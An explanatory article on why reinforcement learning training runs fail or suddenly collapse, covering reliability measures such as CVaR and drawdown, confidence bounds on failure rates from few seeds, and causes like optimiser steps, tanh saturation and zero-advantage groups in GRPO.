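# Guarantees against bad training runs and sudden performance collapse in reinforcement learning

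## What a training run is and what makes one bad

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to act by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, without being shown the right action. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, large language models that write code or solve mathematical problems.

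Researchers usually judge a reinforcement learning method by its average result over several training runs. But someone who trains or uses one particular system depends on a single run, whose result may be far from the average. Two runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce one robot that walks and another that falls over every time it starts.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

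Take a simulated two-legged robot that has to learn to walk. In BipedalWalker, a common test environment, the *state* is a list of 24 numbers that describe the robot's situation at one instant, and an *action* is a list of four numbers that drive its motors. After each action the simulator computes the next state and a *reward*, a single number. A designer might choose a small positive reward for forward progress and a large penalty for a fall. An *episode* runs from the starting position until the robot falls, reaches the end of the course or runs out of time. The *return* is the total reward collected in that episode:

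return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the successive rewards, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, lets the designer give later rewards less weight. With γ = 1, the return is the unweighted sum of the rewards.

The *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. In practice, it is a neural network that turns the 24 numbers into probabilities over actions. The policy's choices are partly random, and often the environment is too, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Its *performance* is therefore its expected return, the average over all starting positions and chance events. For most environments, nobody can compute this average exactly. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by playing each policy from the same 500 starting states. An episode played with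 a fixed policy to observe that policy is called a *rollout*.

### One algorithm, many possible policies

A learning algorithm starts from a network with random weights and lets it act for a while. It uses the recorded rewards to estimate which change to the weights would raise performance, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out. A *training run* is one execution of this loop, from the initial weights to the policy it returns. The *seed* is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, which determines the initial weights, the exploratory actions and the simulator's chance events. Echevarrieta and colleagues therefore write a run as a function of the method, the environment, the seed and the training time.

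*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each run to an individual animal. Runs differ in their initial weights, as animals differ at birth, and in the data they receive, as animals differ in experience. Differences in data can compound because the policy generates the data it learns from. For example, a robot that happens to stumble forward early in one run has some steps to learn from, while in a less lucky run it has only falls.

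Training runs that share a seed can still end with different results. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a predictive model of LunarLander, a game in which a planner used the model to land a small craft on a pad. All the training data came from a fixed set of human-flown episodes. With the same seed and settings, the planner's average return peaked at 99 and ended near −32 when the model was trained on one type of graphics processor, but peaked at 168 and ended near 158 when it was trained on another. Their comparisons did not identify which difference during training was responsible.

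So the returned policy's performance has a probability distribution over runs, and this distribution is often far from a bell curve. Patterson and colleagues ran DQN, a widely used algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, 1,000 times on a task called Mountain Car. Most runs ended with a return near −450 and a minority near −250. The mean was about −425, but hardly any runs had that return.

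On another small task, PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. The chance of seeing none of these bad runs is about 60% with ten runs (0.95¹⁰) and 86% with three. A researcher who runs the usual handful of seeds will therefore probably see no bad runs and report that the algorithm is reliable. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same warning about three seeds, based on distributions estimated from 250 runs each. Small samples can also make comparisons misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes splitting ten runs of one algorithm, identical except for their seeds, into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016).

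### Bad runs, bad episodes and changed conditions

A *failed run* is one whose final policy performs below a stated threshold, regardless of how the run performed earlier in training. The user chooses the threshold. For the walker, it might be crossing the course in 80% of episodes. In a task with a cliff, Patterson and colleagues observed a few DQN runs that would fail by any standard, because their policies immediately jumped off the cliff every time.

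Some runs fail because they never learn anything. *Zero Collapse* (2026) gives an example from a simulated auction. At one setting of its learning rate (the size of its updates), a simple algorithm called REINFORCE failed with all three seeds to find any reward it could learn from. In the same auction, an actor-critic method, which trains a second network to predict returns, improved substantially with all three seeds, then dropped to near-zero reward, out of a possible 25, and stayed there for the rest of training. Such a drop in a run that had already learned to perform well is a *collapse*. The two kinds of failed run would be hard to tell apart by their final scores, but the collapsed runs had good policies earlier in training that somebody could have saved.

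Collapse also occurs outside toy problems. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training language models as coding agents, documents a run whose average reward fell from 0.351 in its first five steps to 0.050 in its last five. The number of turns the model took per task fell from 18.9 to about one. Reward on separate validation tasks fell too, so the collapse was not just a fault in the training measurements. *What Broke & Why* (2026) catalogues failures in reinforcement learning of language models, including runs that look stable for about 80 steps and then suddenly collapse. A run that collapses but recovers before the end is not a failed run, though anyone who had to use the policy during the collapse would have gotten poor results.

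A good policy can also have a bad episode. In their LunarLander study, Smolyanskiy and Shock trained a policy whose average return over 100 fresh episodes was 189.5, about as good as the best alternative they tested. It landed with a return above 200 in 70 of those episodes, but scored below −100 in five, with a worst score of about −420. The training run was fine by the standard of expected return, but the policy it produced has a small chance of failing badly in any episode.

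Performance can also drop because the environment changes. A policy that learned to walk on a level, dry course may fall on ice, even though its network weights have not changed. Performance depends on both the policy and the environment, so a measurement made in one environment no longer applies when that environment is replaced by another. Retraining on the old course with a new seed would not help here, though it might well fix a run that had never learned.

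### Why training against bad episodes does not prevent bad runs

Bad runs and bad episodes are easy to confuse because they can produce the same overall failure rate. Suppose every run of algorithm A produces a robot policy that falls in 5% of its episodes, while 95% of algorithm B's runs produce a policy that never falls and the other 5% produce one that always falls. Across all episodes from all runs, both algorithms have a 5% fall rate. But a single run of A produces a robot that falls occasionally, whereas a single run of B produces one that either never falls or always falls.

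Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning is a remedy for A's problem. It replaces the expected return with an objective that gives extra weight to bad episodes, often the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe the usual procedure. The algorithm plays N episodes with the current policy and updates the policy using only the worst fraction α of them. With N = 100 and α = 0.05, it learns from five episodes. The objective measures risk across episodes within one run, not across the policies that other seeds would have produced, so an unlucky start or a collapse can still ruin the run.

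Training on only the worst episodes can even make a failed run more likely. Early in training, a walking robot may fall immediately in most episodes and get the same return each time. The update weights each episode in the worst fraction α by the gap between its return and the cut-off for that fraction. If all these returns are equal, the gap is zero and the policy does not change. Meanwhile, the algorithm discards the few episodes in which the robot took a step. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success" and analyses the case in which a fraction β of the returns, larger than α, share the same lowest value. The probability that the run avoids getting stuck shrinks exponentially as β − α grows. Luo and Delage reduce the problem by learning from all the episodes, but they still aim for a policy with fewer bad episodes.

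CVaR can be used for either problem. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) applies it to the rollouts of a fixed policy and, separately, to the final performance of many training runs. Only the second use would reveal the problem with algorithm B.

### Failure probability and the lower confidence bound

No finite amount of data can establish a policy's performance with certainty, because the observed episodes may have been lucky. A guarantee therefore comes with a *failure probability* δ, a limit set in advance on the chance that the guarantee does not hold. A *lower confidence bound* is a value computed from data that lies below the true performance with probability at least 1 − δ.

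The simplest way to compute one is Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let n independent observations each lie between 0 and 1, with true mean p and observed mean p̂. For any margin t > 0,

P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

In words, the observed mean rarely exceeds the true one by much, and large excesses become exponentially less likely as n grows. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the lower confidence bound

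L = p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Suppose an engineer watches a finished walking policy in 200 rollouts, and it crosses the course in 180 of them, an observed success rate of 0.90. With δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996/400) ≈ 0.087, so the engineer can claim a true success rate of at least 81.3%. With δ = 0.01, the bound drops only to 79.3%, because δ enters through a logarithm. Adding data has a larger effect. With 1,800 successes in 2,000 rollouts and δ = 0.05, the bound is 87.3%. The same formula holds for returns if the margin is multiplied by the width of the range in which returns can lie.

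The 5% in this example (δ) is the chance that the 200 rollouts go so much better than usual that the bound is false. It is not the chance that the robot falls, which can be as high as 18.7% per episode without contradicting the bound. The calculation assumes that the rollouts are independent, that they come from the environment in which the robot will work, and that nobody picked this policy because it did well in these same rollouts.

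The inequality also holds when each observation is a whole training run. If ten runs out of ten succeed, the lower bound on the algorithm's success rate at δ = 0.05 is only 61%. If the developer has made one run and it succeeded, the margin is 1.22 and the bound falls below zero. Such a bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but too weak to exclude anything. A sharper formula for the case without failures, δ^(1/n), raises the bound to 74% for ten runs and 5% for one. Collecting more rollouts from a single run's policy provides almost no evidence about how the next run would turn out.

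### What a guarantee can be about

A guarantee therefore has to specify what it covers. A guarantee on the *training procedure* means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over seeds and data, a future run will return a policy whose performance is above some value. A developer would want this before paying for a run that cannot be repeated. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives an idea of the expense. Its trials of individual design choices on a fairly small language model took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, and the longer comparisons took 16,000. Some choices became unstable only beyond the smaller scale, so a smaller trial run may not reveal the failure the developer fears.

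Once a run is over, the developer can instead seek a guarantee about the *policy it produced*, such as the 81.3% bound above. That bound holds however erratic the algorithm was, but it does not cover a second run. Microsoft Research's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* explains that checking the policy at this point matters for dialogue systems and video games on personal devices because developers cannot update them often, so a bad policy stays in use for many episodes.

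Some systems have no finished policy because they keep learning while in use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains on the suggestions that users accept or reject and releases new versions throughout the day, so a test of the morning's version does not cover the afternoon's. Cursor also reports that it caught an unwanted change in the behaviour of a second product, a coding agent, through monitoring. It then altered the reward, which helps later users but not those who had already encountered the fault.

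*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) considers a learning system that chooses medical treatments, with each patient as one episode. Dann and colleagues note that performance often drops sharply during learning, for instance when the system starts to explore unfamiliar states. A limit on the *regret*, the total reward lost over all patients compared with the best treatment, is of little use to a patient who arrives during such a drop. That patient needs a bound on how far the current policy could fall short of the optimum. The paper therefore requires the algorithm to issue such a bound before every episode, and all of these bounds must hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that the operator deploy the current policy only when the bound is small enough, and otherwise collect more data.

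## How the risk of a bad run is measured

Chan and colleagues proposed measures of how often an algorithm's runs fail and how much performance may drop during a run, neither of which an average score shows. Most of these measures need only *learning curves*, which record a policy's performance at regular points during training.

### Four measures on five invented runs

The main tool is CVaR, defined as follows. For a quantity X and a fraction α, let VaR_α(X), the "value at risk", be the α-quantile of X, which for α = 0.05 is the value that separates the worst 5% of outcomes from the rest. Then

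CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)].

When X is the final performance of a training run, this is the *CVaR across runs*, the expected performance of the worst runs. Chan and colleagues also apply the formula within a single run, to the changes in performance from one evaluation to the next. This captures sudden drops but can miss a long decline made of small steps, so they also apply it to the *drawdown*. If R_t is the performance at evaluation t, the drawdown at evaluation T is

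Drawdown_T = R_T − max_{t ≤ T} R_t.

*Drawdown* is a run's current performance minus its best performance so far, so it is zero when the run is at its best and negative otherwise. The *interquartile range across runs*, the 75th percentile minus the 25th, measures the spread of the middle half of the runs.

Suppose an engineer trains the walking robot five times. In each run, the engineer records the percentage of episodes in which the robot crosses the course, once before training and at five later points. A 5% tail of five values would be less than one value, so this example uses α = 0.4, which covers the worst two of the five values.

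| Run | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | CVaR of changes | CVaR of drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 90 | +10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | +10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 70 | 80 | −25 | −35 |
| D | 0 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | −10 | −35 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Run C collapses at the third evaluation and then recovers. Its changes are +50, +30, −60, +50 and +10, and the worst two average −25. Its drawdowns are 0, 0, −60, −10 and 0, and the worst two average −35. Run D never loses more than 10 points from one evaluation to the next, so its changes look mild, but its drawdown grows to −40 and its worst two also average −35. C and D therefore get the same drawdown score, although only C ends with a usable policy. Run E gets a perfect drawdown score because it never learns anything and so has no gains to lose.

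The measures across runs use the last column of scores: 90, 90, 80, 30 and 0. The median is 80 and the mean is 58. The CVaR across runs is (0 + 30)/2 = 15. The 25th and 75th percentiles are 30 and 90, so the interquartile range is 60. If run D had ended at 80, the interquartile range would be only 10, though one robot in five would still never cross the course. The interquartile range excludes the lowest quarter of the runs, so it is a poor guide to rare failures.

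Drawdown also depends on how often the engineer evaluates the run. Someone who evaluated run C only at points 2 and 4 would have seen 80 and then 70, and recorded a worst drawdown of −10 instead of −60. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against comparing drawdowns between experiments with different evaluation intervals.

### Median performance and reliability can disagree

Chan and colleagues tested their measures on two groups of algorithms. The first was five continuous-control algorithms (REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC), which learned to move simulated bodies such as an ant and a humanoid. Each algorithm had 30 runs per task, and each run lasted two million steps, with an evaluation every 1,000 steps. The second group was DQN and three algorithms derived from it, tested on 60 Atari games with five runs per game.

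SAC and TD3 were roughly tied for the best median performance during training, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. After training, the policies from both algorithms were relatively unreliable from one rollout to the next. On Atari, Rainbow had a significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

These rankings are now mostly of historical interest, and they don't show how likely a single run is to fail. Scores on different games are not comparable, so Chan and colleagues ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks. An algorithm that ranked first was more reliable than its competitors, but it might still have failed often. A search program had also chosen the settings for each continuous-control task to maximise final performance, so a developer without the budget for such a search might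 see more failures.

These measures are still in use. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained programs to defend simulated computer networks, running each setting 25 times and testing each final policy on 1,000 episodes. They report the interquartile range across runs and the CVaR across test episodes, and recommend that others in their field do the same. They do not report the CVaR across runs, but for their largest network they count how many of the 25 runs found an optimal policy.

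In one setting, the network had 50 machines, the defender moved before the attacker, and the program earned a reward for each step on which no machine was compromised. An optimal policy kept every machine safe, and 23 of the 25 runs found one. The average over the 25 runs was 1.36 compromised machines. If the 23 optimal runs contributed nothing to that average, the other two must have averaged about 17 compromised machines each. The average therefore describes none of the runs, and the interquartile range would be close to zero because the middle half of the runs performed equally well. Going by these 25 runs, an operator who trained once would have had an 8% chance of getting a bad policy.

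### How much a clean record proves

Now suppose that every run so far has succeeded. The formula introduced earlier for this case puts the success rate at δ^(1/n) or more, because at that rate n independent runs would all succeed with a chance of exactly δ. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the failure rate p is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
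|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If none of n training runs fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n for n above about 30, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many runs. Showing at this confidence level that fewer than 1% of runs fail takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing that fewer than 0.1% fail takes almost 3,000.

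Other formulas give similar answers. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained each of its algorithms with 50 seeds and reports a Wilson interval, a standard approximation for proportions. When all 50 seeds met its criterion for success, the interval for a new seed's chance of success was 92.9% to 100%. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 7.1%, compared with 5.8% from the formula above. The limits differ because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% error on each side.

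The *Clopper-Pearson* method extends the same reasoning to cases where some runs have failed. With k failures in n runs, the upper bound is the failure probability p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer failures. In ten runs, one failure instead of none raises the bound from 26% to 39%.

All these calculations assume that the n trials are independent and have the same chance of failure. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), which tests how language models choose among software tools, pools five sets of 200 trials into a single Clopper-Pearson interval. This is valid because every trial starts afresh. Pooling 200 rollouts from each of five training runs to estimate the risk of a bad run would be a serious mistake. If none of the 1,000 rollouts failed, counting each as a training run would give a bound of 0.3%, whereas the correct bound for five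 runs is 45%. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes language models' willingness to disclose failures, accordingly uses the whole retraining run as its unit of analysis, rather than the prompt or sampled answer.

Pooling runs across tasks can hide a high failure rate on a single task. Five runs on each of 60 Atari games make 300 runs. If none failed, the average failure rate over the 60 games would be below 1% with 95% confidence. The failure rate on any one game chosen in advance could still be as high as 45%, because only five of the runs were on that game. The developer also has to define failure before seeing the results and count runs that crashed and had to be restarted.

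The same shortage of data affects CVaR. With 20 runs, the worst 5% is one run, so the estimated 5% CVaR is the score of the worst run. Suppose 5% of an algorithm's runs score 0 and the rest score 90. The true 5% CVaR is 0. But the chance that 20 runs include none that score 0 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and in that case the estimate is 90. Hugging Face's *rl reliability*, a version of Chan and colleagues' software, warns users who supply fewer than ten runs. Ten runs may be enough for a rough interquartile range, but too few to estimate a 5% tail well. Averaging five runs in that tail takes 100 runs in total.

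### Counting collapses in a search agent

*Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the training run ten times for each of two methods, which few papers on language models do. Both methods train a language model with seven billion parameters to answer questions by querying a search engine. In Search-R1, an existing method, the model plans, searches and reads the results in one continuous response, and receives a reward only for the final answer. In M-ASK, which the paper introduces, the same model plays five roles, such as planner and summariser, and receives rewards after each turn. The paper defines a collapse as a fall in score to near zero with no recovery.

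| Method | Collapsed by step 200 | By step 500 | By step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| M-ASK | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At 1,000 steps, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two methods were equally prone to collapse, the probability of a split of nine against none, in either direction, would be about 0.0001 by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. At 200 steps, the split of one against none is no evidence of a difference. An experiment that ended at 200 steps would have missed the problem, so a measured failure rate applies only to runs of the length tested.

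M-ASK's absolute reliability is much less certain. Zero collapses in ten runs is still consistent with a failure rate of 26%, or about one run in four. For Search-R1, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower bound of 61% on the collapse rate at 1,000 steps. Ten runs were therefore enough to show that Search-R1 usually collapses and that M-ASK is much safer, but a developer paying for a single M-ASK run could not rule out a substantial chance that it would collapse.

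Under this definition of collapse, a run that lost half its performance and stayed there would also count as a success in the table, even though its drawdown would be large. The 90% figure is for Search-R1's published code with this model and these settings. Other settings might do better, depending on what causes the collapses.

### What the usual handful of runs can show

Ten runs is more than many papers report. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), by Rishabh Agarwal and four co-authors, argues that most published comparisons ignore the uncertainty that comes from using a finite number of runs. It attributes the small numbers to a shift towards benchmarks that need more computing. *RLiable* (2022), a summary of that work by Agarwal and Castro, puts five runs on each of 50 Atari games at over 1,000 GPU-days. At that rate, 299 runs per game would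 take about 60,000 GPU-days.

Doing more runs was unrealistic, so Agarwal and his co-authors proposed better statistics for the few available. One is the *interquartile mean*, which pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It varies less from experiment to experiment than the median, so researchers need fewer runs to compare typical performance. But the lowest quarter of the scores could all drop to zero without changing it, so it is poorly suited to studying failed runs.

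Their *performance profile* is more useful for this purpose. It plots the fraction of runs that score above each threshold, so a reader can choose a threshold for failure and read off the observed failure rate. They add uncertainty bands by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the observed runs with replacement and recalculating the result. Bootstrapping works poorly for failures that have not yet occurred. If all ten observed runs succeeded, every resample contains only successes, and the bootstrap interval for the failure rate is exactly zero. The formula in the previous section gives an upper bound of 26% for the same data.

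The observed spread can mislead in the same way. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared results from 3 seeds and 20 seeds. On two tasks the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 differed from them. The paper finds that seeds beyond the fifth add little precision on most tasks. Five seeds may be enough to estimate an average, but going from five clean runs to 30 lowers the bound on the failure rate from 45% to 9.5%.

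Comparing two algorithms' failure rates is harder still. For comparing average scores, a common formula for the number of seeds per algorithm is

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/d²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 5 percentage points, *What Broke & Why* calculates that a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per algorithm and a gain of 2 points takes 99. A yes-or-no verdict on each run contains less information than a score. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares a network that has memory with one that does not, estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in the fraction of seeds that learn the task would take 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference 369.

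### When a run is too expensive to repeat

Developers of large models rarely have such numbers. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains language models of 7 and 32 billion parameters to write code, repeats its main runs with three seeds. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores vary by only 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points between seeds, which suggests that typical runs give similar results. But three successful runs cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

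Repeating a smaller version of the run can provide more data. Thirty runs of a small model without a failure put an upper bound of 9.5% on that model's failure rate. The bound applies to the large model only if the large model fails no more often than the small one, which the small runs cannot test.

Another way is to repeat only part of the run. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* restored a saved training state in full, kept the original data order, and changed only the randomness in the answers the model sampled from then on. A developer could start ten such continuations halfway through a run, using about as much compute as five full runs. If none collapsed, the 26% bound would apply to further continuations from that saved state. It would not cover bad luck in the first half, which all ten continuations share, or the effect of a different data order.

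A single run gives no useful bound on how often the training procedure fails, so any claim about that rate has to rest on assumptions about the algorithm and the task. The developer can still compute the drops and drawdowns within that run, and can test the policy it returned with as many rollouts as the budget allows.

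## Why runs fail to learn or collapse

Because a policy generates the data it learns from, one bad update can spoil the data for the next. Echevarrieta and colleagues list this loop among the main reasons performance rises and falls during training. Suppose one update makes the walking robot lean too far forward. Most episodes in the next batch then end quickly in a fall, leaving few steps of walking to learn from. The algorithm computes its next update from this worse data, which can make the lean worse.

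Many algorithms contain a second loop, called *bootstrapping*, in which they estimate the value of a state partly from their own estimate for the next state. An overestimate for one state spreads to the states that lead to it, and the policy favours actions that reach them.

The experiments in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) show the first loop almost in isolation. They trained small networks without correct answers, using a reward that depended only on whether an answer agreed with the majority of the network's own answers. In the runs that collapsed, the reward rose to its maximum of one while accuracy fell to chance, because the network gave the same answer to every input. This happened in 17 of the 42 runs of one network, and those runs would have looked like the best ones if judged by reward alone.

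### Earlier findings from simulated robots

Some runs fail before they ever perform well. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Johan Bjorck, Carla Gomes and Kilian Weinberger, 2021) studied simulated robots that learn from camera images. Much of the variation in performance between random seeds came from a few runs that learned nothing. One cause was the scale of the numbers inside the network. Unlucky initial weights and unlucky early exploration were not to blame.

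A network that controls a robot often ends in the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the numbers entering tanh grow large, the robot drives its motors at full power in every state. The learning signal that could correct this must pass back through tanh, which multiplies it by the slope 1 − tanh²(x). That slope is 1 at x = 0 but only 0.00018 at x = 5. Bjorck and his co-authors rescaled the values just before the last layer. Together with some other fixes, this cut the average standard deviation between runs by more than a factor of three over 21 tasks. At least some failed runs were therefore due to a design fault that developers can remove.

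In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (2023), Nate Rahn and colleagues studied how a single further update could affect a policy that had already learned. For some policies, the return after that update varied widely depending on the random batch of data used, so an ordinary step could preserve a good gait or ruin it. Two policies with the same performance could differ greatly in how much their returns varied. A good test score therefore does not show how close a policy is to a sudden drop, and limiting how far the weights move does not by itself limit the loss of return.

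The optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes, can also produce a large step by itself. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues traced some collapses to Adam, the most common optimiser, in *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a slower running average v of their squares, and moves each weight by the learning rate times m/√v. The usual decay rates are 0.9 for m and 0.999 for v. Suppose a well-trained policy has had gradients near zero for a long time, and the data then change so that every new gradient equals g. After k steps,

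m/√v = (1 − 0.9ᵏ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵏ).

The size of g cancels out, so even a small gradient has this effect. The ratio is 3.2 at the first step, peaks at about 6.6 after 12 steps, and then falls towards 1. Each step therefore moves the weights by several times the learning rate, just when the data have become unfamiliar. If both averages use the same decay rate β, the ratio becomes √(1 − βᵏ), which never exceeds 1. Dohare and colleagues found that using equal decay rates prevented most of these collapses.

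Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant on a floor whose friction changed periodically. A standard algorithm adapted at first but later did badly. Among other changes, more and more of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, so gradients could no longer adjust them. Resetting a small share of little-used units throughout training kept the network able to learn. Loss of plasticity may not show in the score while conditions stay the same, but it becomes a failure when the policy has to relearn something.

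### Good learning at the edge of a cliff

The auction in *Zero Collapse* shows step by step how a policy can collapse. A bid below 5 loses and earns nothing. A bid above 5 wins, and the profit is largest just above 5 because higher bids cost more. Learning therefore moves the policy towards bids just above 5, where a small decrease in the bid reduces the profit to zero.

The policy samples its bids from a normal distribution, which in these experiments starts with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Plain REINFORCE multiplies each bid's contribution to the update by the return that followed, so an episode with zero return contributes nothing. Each batch contains 50 episodes of five auctions, or 250 bids. Suppose an update overshoots and the mean drops to 4 while the standard deviation stays the same. About 2.3% of bids still win, or about six per batch, and these can raise the mean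 again. With a mean of 3.5, 71% of batches contain no winning bid. With a mean of 3, over 99% contain none, so almost every update is zero and the policy can recover only if it happens to sample one of these rare winning bids.

Each setting had three seeds and 500 rounds of training, with these results.

| Algorithm | Learning rate | Outcome for the three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁷ | All improved briefly, then collapsed |
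| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁶ | Two collapsed early, one stayed at low reward |
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁵ | None found the rewarding bids |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁹ | Slow learning, no collapse |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁸ | All improved substantially, then collapsed |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁷ | Collapse came much earlier |

The absence of collapse at 10⁻⁹ is weak evidence of stability, because those runs had not yet come near the high-reward bids that the other runs reached before collapsing.

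A small learning rate does not guarantee a small step either, because the step also depends on the size of the gradient. The paper therefore tested a rule that caps the total length of each weight change. With this cap, REINFORCE kept a high reward for 1,000 rounds on all three seeds at every setting tested, but some actor-critic runs still collapsed. Near one collapse, the second network's value estimates were so wrong that they reversed the ranking of winning and losing bids. Capping the length of a step cannot correct its direction, and trust regions, which limit the change in the policy itself, also depend on a usable estimate of which actions are better.

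### Groups of answers that earn the same reward

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Many developers train such models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a checking program gives each a reward rᵢ, often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

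Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If every answer in the group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If each of G independent answers is correct with probability p, this happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, that is under 1% at p = 0.5, but 43% at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.01. A model that starts on questions far beyond its ability may therefore never begin to learn. The formula is symmetric, so a model that has mastered its questions also gets little signal from them.

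Adding a small reward for partial progress, so that failed answers get different scores, is a natural remedy, but it can destroy a run. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows this with models playing ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. Success earned 10 points, and the models also earned a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. The prediction reward could change an episode's total by at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

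But in a group where every attempt fails, the small extra reward accounts for most of the difference between attempts, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Four failed attempts with extra rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 get advantages of −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Making the extra reward ten times smaller doesn't change these advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks tenfold too. Wang's software pooled up to 200 individual steps per group, which let single steps stand out even more, with advantages of about 7 to 9 in size. Wang tried three weights for the extra reward over a tenfold range, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less.

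Apart from a synthetic task on which the model never started learning, all eleven runs that kept this reward and the usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the policies ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. When Wang removed only the division, performance returned to that of ordinary training. This isolates the cause unusually well, though the evidence comes from one researcher's preprint and one family of models.

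Wang also tried the prediction task as a separate training objective, outside the reward. This did no harm to a 4-billion-parameter model. When the model had 8 billion parameters, two of three seeds got stuck in a failed state, but the third gave the best result obtained with the true prediction signal, so a developer who had run only that seed would have recommended the method.

### Entropy collapse

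*Entropy* measures how varied a policy's choices are:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. It is zero when the policy always makes the same choice and largest when all choices are equally likely. *Entropy collapse* means that this number falls close to zero early in training. The name can mislead, since performance may hold steady or even rise while it happens.

Suppose two methods solve a problem equally well and the model uses each half the time. By chance, one batch contains more correct answers by the first method, so the update strengthens that method more, and the next batch contains even more answers that use it. The model drifts towards one method although neither is better. Once a single answer has a probability of 0.99, all eight answers in a group match it 92% of the time. They then get the same reward, so the question provides no learning signal.

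In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Ganqu Cui and colleagues related performance R to policy entropy H with the fitted curve R = −a·exp(H) + b, where a and b depend on the model and data. When H falls to zero, R reaches its maximum of b − a. On this account, entropy collapse makes a run level off early but does not by itself make it crash.

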